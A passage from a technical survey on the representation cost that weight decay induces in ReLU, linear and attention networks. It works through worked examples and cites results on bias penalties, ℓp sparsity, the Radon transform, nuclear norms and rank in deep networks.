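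For example, the function 1 − |x − 1| has slope 1 up to x = 1 and slope −1 after that. Its slope changes by 2 in total and its end slopes add up to 0, so its cost is 2. The network 1 − ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x) achieves this cost. The straight line f(x) = x has no folds, but its cost is also 2 because its end slopes add up to 2. The quadratic curve from the previous section, whose slope rises from 0 to 1, has a cost of 1.

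The cost depends on the total change in slope, counting increases and decreases alike. A ramp that starts flat, climbs from 0 to 1,000 at slope 1 and then levels off has a cost of 2, whereas a zigzag with slopes 1 and −1 has a cost of 2 for every turn, however small its teeth. Where the turns are and how abruptly they happen don't affect the cost. By contrast, a penalty on ∫(f″)², which is common in curve fitting, is infinite for any function with a corner.

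### Many functions with the same cost

Since abrupt and gradual changes in slope cost the same, more than one function may fit the data at the lowest cost. Suppose the data are four (input, target) pairs, (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3). Any fit has average slope 0 between the first two points and average slope 2 between the last two, so its slope must change by at least 2. The function 2·ReLU(x − 1.5) fits all four points with a single abrupt change in slope and costs 2. Connecting the points with straight lines gives ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2), which also costs 2. A smooth version that equals (x − 1)² between 1 and 2 has the same cost. At x = 1.5, the three functions return 0, 0.5 and 0.25.

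Savarese and colleagues proved that joining neighbouring data points with straight lines always gives one of the lowest-cost fits, if we choose the slopes beyond the first and last points well. They also trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden neurons on the same ten points, with a very weak penalty (λ = 10⁻⁵). Both networks reached the lowest possible cost, 4.35, but computed visibly different functions, so the penalty cannot explain the difference.

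### A free linear term

Many networks have a skip connection, which passes the input around the hidden layer. Here it adds a term ax + c, and the penalty does not include a or c. The network could already compute such a term with two neurons, so the skip connection adds no new functions. But the penalty no longer applies to the linear part, so the cost becomes ∫|f″|.

A skip connection can change which function is selected. Suppose the data are just (0, 0) and (1, 1). With a skip connection, the straight line f(x) = x is the only fit with cost 0, so the network predicts −1 at x = −1. Without one, the line has cost 2, while ReLU(x) has cost 1, the lowest possible for any fit. Other fits also have cost 1, and their predictions at x = −1 take every value from −1 to 0.

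### Penalising the biases

In practice, weight decay often leaves out the biases, and a common belief is that including them makes little difference. Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, showed that in theory it changes which functions are cheapest. A penalised bias counts as one more incoming weight, so a neuron with its fold at t costs |v|·√(1 + t²) instead of |v|. For a network with a free linear term, the cost of a function becomes

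R(f) = ∫ √(1 + x²)·|f″(x)| dx.

The three fits to the four points no longer tie:

| Fit | Output at x = 1.5 | Cost, biases unpenalised | Cost, biases penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fold at 1.5 | 0 | 2 | 3.61 |
| Smooth curve between 1 and 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 3.62 |
| Folds at 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.65 |

Merging the two neurons of the connect-the-dots function lowers the cost because of the triangle inequality. We can represent each neuron by a vector containing its incoming weight and bias, both multiplied by its outgoing weight. The two neurons are then (1, −1) and (1, −2), and their sum, (2, −3), represents the single neuron ReLU(2x − 3) = 2·ReLU(x − 1.5). This neuron gives the same outputs at all four data points because none of them lies strictly between the two folds. Its cost is the length of the sum, √13 ≈ 3.61, which is less than the sum of the lengths, √2 + √5 ≈ 3.65. If the penalty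 ignores the biases, only the first entries count, so the merged neuron costs 2, the same as the two separate neurons together.

Boursier and Flammarion proved that with penalised biases and a free linear term, the minimum-norm fit is always unique. It also has the fewest folds of any fit, as long as no six consecutive points form a convex or concave stretch, where the slopes of the connecting lines keep increasing or keep decreasing. But when they generated random data with convex stretches of about 35 points, the minimum-norm fit rarely had the fewest folds. The fewest possible was 17, and the minimum-norm fit could apparently have almost 34.

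The weight √(1 + x²) also makes the result depend on where the data lie. If we shift the four points so that the single fold is at zero, the fit with one fold has a cost of 2 and the connect-the-dots fit has a cost of 2.24. If we instead move the original points 100 to the right, both fits have a cost of about 203.01. The fit with one fold still has the lower cost, but by less than a millionth, which would hardly affect training. Centring the inputs can therefore matter as much as penalising the biases.

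Boursier and Flammarion also trained networks with 200 hidden neurons, no skip connection and λ = 10⁻³ on a small data set. When the penalty included the biases, the learned function had two folds, the minimum for those data. When it left them out, the folds were scattered and part of the function was almost smooth. But when training started from small weights, the function had few folds under either penalty. They attribute this to implicit bias, since gradient descent updates biases and weights in the same way. They therefore argue that the cost with biases is the better model of training, even when the explicit penalty omits them.

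### Penalties that give the fewest folds

A different penalty can guarantee the fewest folds for any data. In *Global Minimizers of $\ell^p$-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks*, Nakhleh and Nowak (2025) raise each neuron's product |v·w| to the power p, where 0 < p < 1. With one input, a free linear term and unpenalised biases, the cost of a function is then the sum of |c|ᵖ over its slope changes c. One change of 2 has a cost of 2ᵖ, which is less than the total cost of 2 for two changes of 1. Splitting the same change into n equal parts gives a cost of 2ᵖ·n¹⁻ᵖ, which grows without limit as n increases, so smooth curves have infinite cost.

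For N data points, they prove that every minimiser has at most N − 2 folds and the lowest possible ∫|f″|. The second property is useful because a fit with the fewest folds can otherwise have arbitrarily large slope changes. For all but finitely many values of p, the minimiser is unique, apart from ties between functions with the same set of slope changes. When p is small enough, the minimiser has the fewest folds possible.

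How small p must be depends on the data. Consider six points at x = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with targets 0, 0, 1, 12, 33 and 55, which form a convex stretch. Only one fit has two folds, at about 1.91 and 3.09, and its slope changes by 11 at each. Another fit has folds at 1, 2.5 and 4, with slope changes of 1, 20 and 1.

| Cost | Two folds | Three folds |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 22 | 22 |
| Weights and biases | 59.44 | 59.39 |
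| p = 0.5 | 6.63 | 6.47 |
| p = 0.3 | 4.11 | 4.46 |

The fit with two folds is preferred only when p is below about 0.44. The second row is a small example where penalising the biases fails to give the fewest folds. Nakhleh and Nowak know no efficient way to find the threshold for larger data sets, although in theory one could find it by checking exponentially many candidates.

The theorem concerns global minimisers of a non-convex objective, and training may not reach one. In experiments on synthetic data, networks trained with these penalties became sparse much earlier than those trained with AdamW or without a penalty. On the one-input data set, training with p = 0.4 found the fit with the fewest folds.

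### Classification with one input

*Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (Drabik, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) determines exactly which functions need the smallest parameter norm to classify one-dimensional training data with a margin of at least 1 on every example. From left to right, the training labels form stretches of equal labels separated by switches. The theorem assumes at least three switches, with the first two stretches to the left of zero and the last two to the right.

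If the biases are unpenalised, the optimal functions run in a straight line between the two points on either side of each switch, with outputs of exactly 1 and −1 at those points. They fold only within the intermediate stretches, and are concave on positive stretches and convex on negative ones. Many functions usually satisfy these conditions, and they all have the same cost because the slopes at the ends of each stretch fix the total change in slope. If the biases are penalised, the optimal function is unique. It has one fold per intermediate stretch, where the straight lines from the two neighbouring switches meet. With r switches, it has r − 1 folds, the fewest possible.

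A skip connection does not change any of these optimal functions, but it affects whether training can get stuck. With a skip connection, every KKT point of the least-norm problem is a global minimum, which is not true without one. For example, with labels 1, −1, 1 and −1 at inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2, the optimal function has slopes −2, 1 and −2. Its slope changes by 3 at each of two folds, so its cost is 6. Without a skip connection and with unpenalised biases, there are also KKT points with costs of 7 and 11.

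This does not close the gap in the margin theorem for homogeneous networks, because that theorem excludes skip connections. Weight decay avoids this problem. Drabik and colleagues prove that if a network has a skip connection and the weight decay is weak enough, every stationary point of the penalised logistic loss that classifies all the examples correctly is a global minimum.

Weak weight decay also narrows the choice among the tied functions. They have the same norm, but their margins differ at the data points inside a stretch, and larger margins give a lower logistic loss. Only the functions with the largest margins at all these points remain. With unpenalised biases, this means that all the folds in a stretch must lie between two particular neighbouring inputs. Most least-norm functions therefore cannot arise as limits of training with a vanishing penalty.

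### Several inputs and the Radon transform

With d inputs, a neuron's fold is a hyperplane, which is a line for two inputs and a plane for three. If a finite network has a free linear term, unpenalised biases and no two neurons with the same fold, its cost is the sum, over all folds, of the change in slope across each one. A function that bends smoothly in many directions has no such list of folds, so we first need to work out how much of its bending belongs to each hyperplane.

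The Laplacian of f is the sum of its second derivatives along all the coordinate axes. At any point x, it equals the combined weight of all the neurons whose folds pass through x. We therefore know the sum at every point and want to find the weight of every hyperplane. Medical scanners solve a related problem, in which an X-ray beam measures the total density of the tissue along a line and a computer reconstructs the image from the totals for many lines. The Radon transform, the mathematical version of these measurements, takes a function and returns its integral over every hyperplane.

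Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, used it to find the cost of a function with any number of inputs. Describe a hyperplane by its direction w, a vector of length 1 perpendicular to it, and its signed distance b from the origin. Let F(w, b) be the integral of f over that hyperplane. If d is odd and f is sufficiently smooth and integrable, then

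R(f) = 1/(2(2π)ᵈ⁻¹) · ∫∫ |∂ᵈ⁺¹F(w, b)/∂bᵈ⁺¹| db dw.

We slice f with parallel hyperplanes, integrate over each slice, and differentiate the integral d + 1 times as the slice moves. We then add up the absolute values over all positions and directions. With one input, a hyperplane is a single point, F is f itself, and the formula reduces to ∫|f″|. Ongie and colleagues extend the definition to even d and to functions with sharp folds, for which these derivatives do not exist in the ordinary sense.

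### What the cost favours

Functions that vary in only one direction have a low cost. If f(x) = g(w·x) for a vector w of length 1, all its folds are parallel, and its cost is ∫|g″| for any number of inputs. A ridge with the profile (1 − t²)² between t = −1 and t = 1, and zero elsewhere, has a cost of 6.16. The round bump with the same profile in every direction, (1 − ‖x‖²)² inside the unit ball, has a cost of 46.3 with three inputs. With five inputs, its cost is infinite because it is not smooth enough at the edge of the ball. With d inputs, where d is odd and at least 3, the bump (1 − ‖x‖²)ᵏ has a finite cost only if k is at least (d + 1)/2. Bumps that are smooth enough have a finite cost in every dimension.

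Narrow bumps also have a high cost. Shrinking a function to a tenth of its width without changing its height multiplies the cost by ten, so the three-input bump with radius 0.1 has a cost of 463. If spikes had a low cost, the least-norm fit could put a spike on every data point and be zero elsewhere.

The cost tends to be lower for functions that bend across few hyperplanes, but it measures the total bending, not the number of hyperplanes. With two inputs, |x₁| + |x₂| has two folds and a cost of 4, while the cone √(x₁² + x₂²) bends across every line through the origin and has a cost of π ≈ 3.14. Part of the difference comes from their steepness. If we scale the first function so that both have a maximum slope of 1, its cost falls to 2.83, slightly below the cone's.

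Without a free linear term, the cost again needs a correction, which is more complicated than with one input. With one input, |x| + x equals 2·ReLU(x) and costs 2, the same as |x| alone, because the linear part only determines which way the neurons face. With two inputs, |x₁| + x₂ costs 4. Its linear part is perpendicular to the bending, so the neurons that produce |x₁| cannot also produce x₂, and the costs of the two terms add.

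The formula also separates these networks from kernel methods, which fit data with a fixed set of features and penalise a norm that comes from an inner product. Such a norm obeys the parallelogram law,

‖f + g‖² + ‖f − g‖² = 2‖f‖² + 2‖g‖².

Two neurons with outgoing weight 1, incoming weights of length 1 and different folds each cost 1, and their sum and difference both cost 2. The left side of the parallelogram law is then 8 and the right side is 4, so no kernel produces this cost.

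### The pyramid function

Some simple functions cannot be computed by one hidden layer at any finite cost. The pyramid function with two inputs,

max(0, 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|),

has height 1 at the origin and falls in four flat faces to zero at the edge of a diamond. Two hidden layers can compute it exactly with five neurons. Four in the first layer produce |x₁| and |x₂|, and one in the second layer applies ReLU to 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|.

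With one hidden layer, every neuron's fold runs along a complete line, but the pyramid's folds end at the edge of the diamond. A finite network could produce that edge only by adding folds that continue outside it, where the function should be flat. Ongie and colleagues proved that removing the unwanted parts with infinitely many neurons takes infinite cost. The same holds in every dimension from two upwards for the general pyramid max(0, 1 − ‖x‖₁), where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the inputs. With one input, the corresponding tent has a finite cost of 4, because its folds are single points and don't extend beyond the tent.

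They conjectured a general rule, which McCarty (2023) proved in *Piecewise Linear Functions Representable with Infinite Width Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*. A continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces has a finite cost only if some finite network with one hidden layer computes it exactly. The idea is that a sharp crease must come from an individual neuron with non-zero weight. Removing all such neurons leaves a continuous spread of infinitely many neurons, each with zero weight on its own. McCarty shows that such a spread can produce a piecewise linear function only if it contributes no bending, so it cannot cancel a neuron's crease where that crease extends past the function's own.

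This does not contradict the theorem that a wide enough network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. Such networks can come as close to the pyramid as we like on any bounded region, but their weights must grow without bound as the region grows. With finitely many training examples, the cost stays finite, so weight decay can still select a function that matches the pyramid at every example.

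### As many neurons as data points

Although the formulas allow infinitely many neurons, fitting N data points never requires more than N. Parhi and Nowak (2020) proved this for any number of inputs, d, in *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines*. They minimise a data-fitting loss plus the Radon cost over all functions with finite cost, and show that at least one minimiser is a network with at most N − (d + 1) neurons and an unpenalised linear term. That term has d + 1 coefficients, including the constant, and the theorem assumes that the inputs vary enough to determine them all. With 100 examples and ten inputs, 89 neurons are enough.

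The previous section reached a similar number by counting the neurons needed to reproduce a network's outputs at the training inputs. The harder part here is showing that a minimiser exists. The standard existence arguments require a bounded range of possible neurons, but folds can lie arbitrarily far from the origin. Parhi and Nowak therefore use techniques from the theory of splines, which are smoothly joined piecewise polynomials. They also restrict how fast the functions may grow so that the functions with zero cost form a finite-dimensional space.

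The theorem guarantees that a small minimiser exists, but others may be much larger. For the four points at the start of this section, there is a minimiser with at most two neurons, but the smooth curve is also a minimiser, and no finite network can compute it. Nakhleh and Nowak show that, with several inputs, no minimiser of an ℓᵖ penalty has more than N active neurons. For small enough p, these minimisers have the fewest non-zero incoming weights and biases. With one input they also minimise the ordinary cost, but the proof does not show this for several inputs.

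### How close the cheapest fit comes to the target

Suppose that the data come from an unknown function without noise. Li, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation in Weighted Variation Spaces*, ask how quickly the minimum-norm interpolant approaches that function as the data become denser. The inputs lie in the unit ball, and h is the largest distance from any point in the ball to the nearest data point. For ReLU networks they prove that

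error ≤ C·h^(3/4)·‖f‖,

where the error is the square root of the integral of the squared difference over the ball, and C depends only on d. The bound holds once h is small enough. If no data point is closer to the boundary than a fixed multiple of h, no better power of h is possible for the class as a whole.

The result applies to a particular space and norm. A neuron a·ReLU(w·x − t), with w of length 1 and t between −1 and 1, costs

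(1 − t)^((d+2)/4)·|a|.

The space contains every function that a finite or infinite network of such neurons can represent with a finite total penalty, and ‖f‖ is the lowest total penalty for f. With ten inputs, the factor is 1 for a fold through the centre of the ball and 0.001 for a fold at t = 0.9. A neuron that is active only on a small cap near the boundary therefore adds very little to the total, whereas under ordinary weight decay it adds |a|, like any other neuron.

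Some minimum-norm interpolant in this space needs no more neurons than there are data points. The rate also holds for interpolants whose norm exceeds the minimum, as long as it is at most a fixed multiple of the target's norm. Li and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the interpolants converge fast enough as the data become denser, and their neurons are not too numerous or too similar, the target must belong to the space.

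With many inputs, the bound falls slowly as data points are added. Halving it requires shrinking h by a factor of about 2.5, which with ten inputs takes roughly 10,000 times as many data points.

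## Working out the cost for deep networks and attention layers

Nobody has found a general formula for the representation cost of networks with more than one hidden layer. A formula does exist for linear networks, which have no activation functions, and it also applies to the matrix products inside attention layers. For deep ReLU networks, researchers have found bounds, some general properties and a partly understood limit for infinite depth. Unless stated otherwise, the parameter cost below is the sum of squared weights, excluding biases, divided by the number of layers L. With one hidden layer, L is 2, so this is half the sum of squares, as before.

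### Linear networks

A linear network with L layers computes f(x) = W_L···W₂W₁x, so its function is a single matrix A, the product of its layers. Suppose first that there is one input, one output and one weight per layer. The product of the weights is the slope a, and the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives

(w₁² + … + w_L²)/L ≥ |w₁w₂···w_L|^(2/L) = |a|^(2/L).

The two sides are equal when all the weights have the same absolute value. A larger matrix stretches its inputs by different factors in different perpendicular directions. These factors are the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, and the number of non-zero ones is the rank. If the network gives each direction its own chain of L equal weights, the cost is

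R(A) = σ₁^(2/L) + σ₂^(2/L) + …

No other factorisation has a smaller parameter norm. Dai and colleagues state this as a theorem for networks whose hidden layers are at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output.

The number of layers does not affect which matrices such a network can compute, but it does affect which ones are cheap:

| Layers | Cost of singular values (4, 0) | Cost of singular values (2, 2) |
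|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.83 |
| Limit of infinite depth | 1 | 2 |

With one layer, weight decay favours the matrix that stretches in two directions. With two layers, the cost is the sum of the singular values, called the nuclear norm, and the two matrices have equal cost. With four layers, the rank-1 matrix has the lower cost. As the number of layers L grows, σ^(2/L) tends to 1 for every non-zero singular value σ, so the cost tends to the number of non-zero singular values, which is the rank.

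If the network has only one output, the matrix is a single row β, whose only singular value is its length ‖β‖. The cost is ‖β‖^(2/L), so the ranking of functions by cost is the same at every depth L. A deep linear network with one output therefore has the same minimum-norm interpolant as ordinary linear regression.

### Other architectures for linear functions

That last result holds only for fully connected layers. In a diagonal network, each input has its own chain of weights, so the cost of β is the sum of |βᵢ|^(2/L) over the inputs. A convolution multiplies each frequency of its input by a separate number, so a linear convolutional network has the same cost formula, applied to the Fourier transform of β. Dai and colleagues prove this for filters that are as wide as the input and wrap around at the ends, followed by a fully connected output layer.

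For example, take four inputs and four layers. One function doubles the first input, and the other adds up all four inputs:

| Architecture | Cost of β = (2, 0, 0, 0) | Cost of β = (1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Diagonal | 1.41 | 4 |
| Convolutional | 4 | 1.41 |

Suppose the only training example has input (1, 0, 0, 0) and target 1. The fully connected and diagonal networks both select β = (1, 0, 0, 0) and predict 0 for the new input (0, 1, 0, 0). The convolutional network selects a β with a single frequency, either (1, 1, 1, 1) or (1, −1, 1, −1), and predicts 1 or −1 respectively.

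A linear residual network adds the outputs of paths with different numbers of layers. Dai and colleagues show that the cost of a very small function is about what it would be on the shortest path alone, and the cost of a very large function is about what it would be on the longest. Suppose a network has one path with a single layer and another with four, and the cost is the full sum of squares. A slope of 0.1 has a cost of 0.01 on the short path and 1.26 on the long one, whereas a slope of 100 has costs of 10,000 and 40. Multiplying two functions by the same factor can therefore change which one has the lower cost. In this network, a function with singular values (0.4, 0) has twice the cost of one with (0.2, 0.2), but one with (400, 0) has a lower cost than one with (200, 200).

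Single-output linear networks without shared weights can produce a cost of the form Σ|βᵢ|ᵖ only if 2/p is a whole number. This allows p = 1, 2/3 and 1/2, for example, but not 1.5.

### Query and key matrices

An attention head without normalised queries and keys uses its query and key matrices only through their product, W_QW_Kᵀ. This product is a two-layer linear network, so with weight decay on both matrices, its cost is its nuclear norm. If we instead store the product as one matrix and penalise half the sum of its squared entries, the cost is half the sum of its squared singular values.

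Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, work out what this changes in a simple problem. The model has to match a given matrix, and the loss is half the sum of squared errors. If the matrix is the product of two penalised factors, the solution subtracts λ from every singular value of the target and replaces negative results with zero. If it is a single penalised matrix, the solution divides every singular value by 1 + λ. For λ = 0.5:

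| Singular value of the target | Two penalised factors | One penalised matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.53 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

The factorised model reduces the rank from five to three. The single matrix keeps rank five for any λ.

Two of their theorems bring this closer to actual training. The first shows that this factorisation, unlike the parametrisation of a ReLU network, adds no local minima. With two linear factors A and B, the local minima of the penalised loss correspond exactly to the local minima of the loss plus λ times the nuclear norm, among matrices whose rank is at most the head size.

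The second theorem shows how quickly the penalty approaches the nuclear norm of ABᵀ. The two are equal when AᵀA = BᵀB, the matrix version of balance. Under gradient flow, the loss changes AᵀA and BᵀB by the same amount, so only weight decay affects their difference, which shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt), where t is the training time. If the weights stay bounded, the penalty is therefore close to the nuclear norm long before training converges.

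A similar result holds without a penalty. According to *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention* (2024), gradient flow on separate key and query matrices minimises the nuclear norm of their product in a margin problem, whereas gradient descent on the combined matrix minimises the Euclidean norm of its entries. Many theoretical papers use the combined matrix because it is simpler, so they study a different bias from the one that separate matrices produce.

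This difference can affect predictions on new data. In *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions*, Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues (2025) analyse a head that uses the same matrix W for queries and keys, so the sum of squared entries of W is exactly the nuclear norm of WWᵀ, without any balancing. They derive the test error in the limit of many dimensions using arguments from statistical physics. The derivation is not a complete proof, but simulations with 100 dimensions agree with it. Training W gave better predictions than training the entries of the product directly, even though the second model can represent more functions. The target matrix in their main example has half the full rank, so a preference for low rank suits it well.

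These results use the factorisation of each product that has the lowest penalty. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) instead draws the entries of both factors from a Gaussian distribution and works out which products are likely. Large singular values are then penalised roughly as in the nuclear norm, and small ones roughly as in the sum of squares. If the head is much wider than the model's internal vectors, the sum of squares describes the penalty for singular values of all sizes. Heads in real transformers are usually much narrower than those vectors.

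### Attention in trained language models

Kobayashi and colleagues also trained transformers with 125 million parameters on the Pile, a large collection of text, varying the weight decay in the attention layers. They measured rank as the share of singular values needed to reach 95% of their sum. Stronger weight decay clearly lowered this share for both the query-key and value-output products in the attention layers. In the trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model, the query and key matrices were nearly balanced, and the penalty almost equalled the nuclear norm.

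The lower rank barely improved the predictions. With weight decay of λ = 0.1 in the feedforward layers, raising the attention decay from 0 to 0.1 changed the test perplexity (lower is better) from 11.72 to 11.67, and raising it to 0.25 gave 11.70, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.03. Weight decay in the feedforward layers had a larger effect. With attention decay at 0.1, raising the feedforward decay from 0 to 0.25 lowered the perplexity from 11.92 to 11.52.

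In 2026, Han and colleagues repeated the rank measurements on larger models. In OLMo-2 models with a billion parameters, stronger weight decay again lowered the rank, but at the usual λ = 0.1 the query-key and value-output products both stayed close to full rank. At λ = 1, the rank of the query-key product fell by about half, while the value-output product stayed close to full rank. In Llama-2 models, the rank of the value-output product was stable up to λ = 1 and then collapsed, along with performance.

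So a correct formula for the penalty does not guarantee a visible effect on the function. A nuclear norm penalty removes a singular value only if doing so raises the loss by less than it lowers the penalty, and at the default strength this rarely happens in these models. The formula also treats the two products alike, so the difference between them must come from the loss or the optimiser. Changing λ also changes the effective learning rate, so the measured reduction may not all be due to the nuclear norm.

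Some transformers also normalise each query and key vector before computing the scores. The scores then no longer depend only on the product W_QW_Kᵀ. As with other normalisation layers, the penalty on W_Q can be arbitrarily small for any function. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) therefore replaces ordinary weight decay on selected matrices with an approximate nuclear norm penalty. In preliminary experiments on modular addition, the effective rank of the query and key matrices collapsed quickly. When there were few training examples, the change also improved grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted the training data.

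*Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) applies a nuclear norm penalty directly to each weight matrix in LLaMA models with 124 to 500 million parameters. At the same validation loss, the resulting models were easier to compress to low rank and ran faster than models trained with ordinary weight decay. This fits the theory, since ordinary weight decay favours low rank only where matrices multiply each other directly.

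### Linear layers before a ReLU layer

The simplest way to combine depth with a nonlinearity is to put extra linear layers in front of a single ReLU layer. Ongie and Willett (2022), in *The Role of Linear Layers in Nonlinear Interpolating Networks*, study

f(x) = a·ReLU(W_{L−1}···W₁x + b) + c.

The extra layers add no new functions, because their product is a single matrix, W, but they do change the weight-decay penalty. By the formula for linear networks, the smallest penalty for building W from L − 1 layers is proportional to the sum of its singular values, each raised to the power 2/(L − 1), so weight decay favours a W of low rank. The rows of W are the incoming weight vectors of the ReLU neurons, and low rank means that these vectors span few dimensions.

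Two networks with two neurons each show the effect. In the first, the incoming weights are parallel, and in the second they are perpendicular:

| Layers | ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − 1) | ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Limit of infinite depth | 1 | 2 |

With a single input, all the incoming weights are parallel anyway, so the cost with L layers is the two-layer cost raised to the power 2/L. The extra layers therefore do not change which fits have the lowest cost.

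With several inputs, deeper networks don't always favour parallel neurons. Ongie and Willett place training points along two rays from the origin. When the angle between the rays is 99°, the three-layer fit with the smallest weight norm has parallel neurons, unlike the smallest-norm two-layer fit. At 94°, the two-layer solution has a smaller norm than the parallel one even in the three-layer network. Neither ray points along the direction the parallel neurons share, so these neurons need larger weights to produce the same outputs. At the smaller angle, this increases the norm by more than the lower rank reduces it.

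As the number of linear layers grows, the cost tends to the number of independent directions in which the function varies. *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index Models* (Parkinson, Ongie and Willett, 2023) calls this number the index rank. It is 1 for the first function in the table and 2 for the second. It equals the number of non-zero singular values of the matrix ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ averaged over the inputs, where ∇f(x) lists the slopes of f at x. At finite depth, small singular values indicate that the function hardly varies in the corresponding directions.

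Parkinson and colleagues tested this with ordinary training on synthetic data. When the true function varied in only a few directions, networks with a moderate number of linear layers estimated those directions accurately and predicted better, including on inputs from a different distribution. The bias towards functions that vary in few directions is present whatever the data, so it helps only if the true function has this structure.

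### Very deep ReLU networks

If every hidden layer has a ReLU, the infinite-depth limit involves two other kinds of rank. Let the Jacobian at x be the matrix of slopes of all the outputs with respect to all the inputs. The Jacobian rank of f is the highest rank of this matrix at any point where it exists. The bottleneck rank is the smallest k for which f can pass through k numbers, meaning that one piecewise linear function compresses the input to k numbers and another computes the outputs from them. Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, proves for bounded sets of inputs that

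Jacobian rank ≤ limit of R(f) ≤ bottleneck rank.

The upper bound comes from constructing a network whose first few layers compress the input to k numbers and whose last few compute the outputs. The layers in between copy the k numbers, which takes k weights of size 1 per layer. In a very deep network almost all layers are copying layers, so the average cost per layer approaches k.

The lower bound on the cost comes from the network's behavior near one input, where each ReLU multiplies its neuron's total by 0 or 1. The Jacobian there is therefore a product of L matrices with norms no larger than those of the weight matrices. The formula for linear networks then gives the bound, which tends to the rank of the Jacobian.

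The two ranks can differ. One example is a function f on the square ring where the larger of |x₁| and |x₂| is between 1 and 2. It replaces every coordinate above 1 with 1 and every coordinate below −1 with −1, which moves each point onto the outline of the inner square. Near each point, at least one output coordinate is constant, so the Jacobian rank is 1. But f leaves the points on the outline where they are, so any compression must send them to different places. No continuous map from a closed loop to a line can do this, so the bottleneck rank is 2. Jacot conjectures that the limiting cost always equals the bottleneck rank, which is still an open question. *Which Frequencies do CNNs Need?* (2024) has similar bounds and a similar conjecture for convolutional networks.

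For a network with one output, every non-constant function has both ranks equal to 1, because a single number, the output itself, is enough to determine the output. The limiting cost therefore does not distinguish a straight line from a wildly oscillating curve.

With several outputs, the preference for low rank can favor a function whose rank is too low. Any finite training set has a perfect fit of bottleneck rank 1, because we can project the inputs onto a line on which no two of them coincide and then interpolate the targets along that line. The lowest possible cost of fitting the training set is therefore at most 1 + C/L, where C depends on the data. A deep enough network at the global minimum will be close to rank 1 even if the true function has a higher rank. A linear network does not have this problem, since a matrix of too low a rank usually cannot fit the data.

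Jacot (2023), in *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, adds the next term of the expansion. The full sum of squared weights is approximately

L × rank + regularity,

where the regularity term does not grow with L. For linear networks, it is twice the natural logarithm of the product of the non-zero singular values. With 20 layers, this gives 22.77 for singular values (4, 0) and 42.77 for (2, 2), close to the exact costs of 22.97 and 42.87. For ReLU networks, the term is at least the same expression for the Jacobian, at points where the Jacobian has the limiting rank. It therefore penalises steep functions, and it can separate functions that have the same rank.

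The regularity term also raises the cost of rank-1 fits, because a curve that passes through many scattered targets has to be steep. If the true rank is k, the term grows like 2(1 − 1/k)·log N, where N is the number of examples. For k = 2, going from a thousand to a million examples adds about 7 to the cost of a rank-1 fit, while using rank 1 instead of rank 2 lowers the cost by 1 per layer. By this estimate, a thousand times as much data raises the depth at which the rank-1 fit has the lower cost by only about seven layers.

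In practice, Jacot never observed training produce a fit whose rank was too low. On synthetic data of rank 2, networks of moderate depth sometimes ended at a higher rank, and the rank fell as depth increased. Beyond 25 layers, training failed and all the weights went to zero. Over each range of depths with the same rank, the sum of squared weights grew linearly with depth, with a slope equal to that rank, as the expansion predicts.

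Low rank may also make predictions less sensitive to individual training examples. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (El Harzli, Nam and colleagues, 2026) studies when a minimum-norm network is stable, meaning that replacing one training example changes it only slightly. If the early layers are stable and the next weight matrix is close to rank 1, the whole network is stable. The paper also constructs an unstable network whose early layers are stable but are not followed by a matrix close to rank 1. The theorems assume that training finds the global minimum, which gradient flow does not always do.

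### A quasi-norm for deep ReLU networks

At finite depth, Ongie and Parhi establish two rules for fully connected ReLU networks with L layers and unlimited width. First, running two networks side by side and adding their outputs gives

R(f + g) ≤ R(f) + R(g).

Second, multiplying every weight by c^(1/L), and adjusting the biases to match, multiplies the function by c. Hence

R(cf) = c^(2/L)·R(f)

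for positive c. A norm should double when the function doubles, and R^(L/2) does. But taking this power spoils the triangle inequality, which then holds only up to a factor of 2^(L/2 − 1). That factor is 1 for two layers, 2 for four and 16 for ten. So R^(L/2) is a quasi-norm, except that it ignores constants added to the function, because the penalty leaves out the biases.

This alone does not rule out that the triangle inequality also holds without the extra factor. Ongie and Parhi show that it fails if the network has more than two layers, at least two inputs and at least two outputs, and if the set of inputs contains a small ball. An example on the whole plane is

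f(x) = (ReLU(x₁), 0) and g(x) = (0, ReLU(x₂)).

Each function needs one weight of size 1 per layer, so each costs 1 at every depth. At a point where x₁ and x₂ are both positive, the Jacobian of their average has singular values ½ and ½. By a lemma in the paper, the product of the two largest singular values is at most (R/2)^L, so the average's cost R is at least 2^(1 − 2/L). Running the two networks side by side achieves this minimum. It is 1 with two layers and about 1.41 with four, and it approaches 2 as the number of layers grows.

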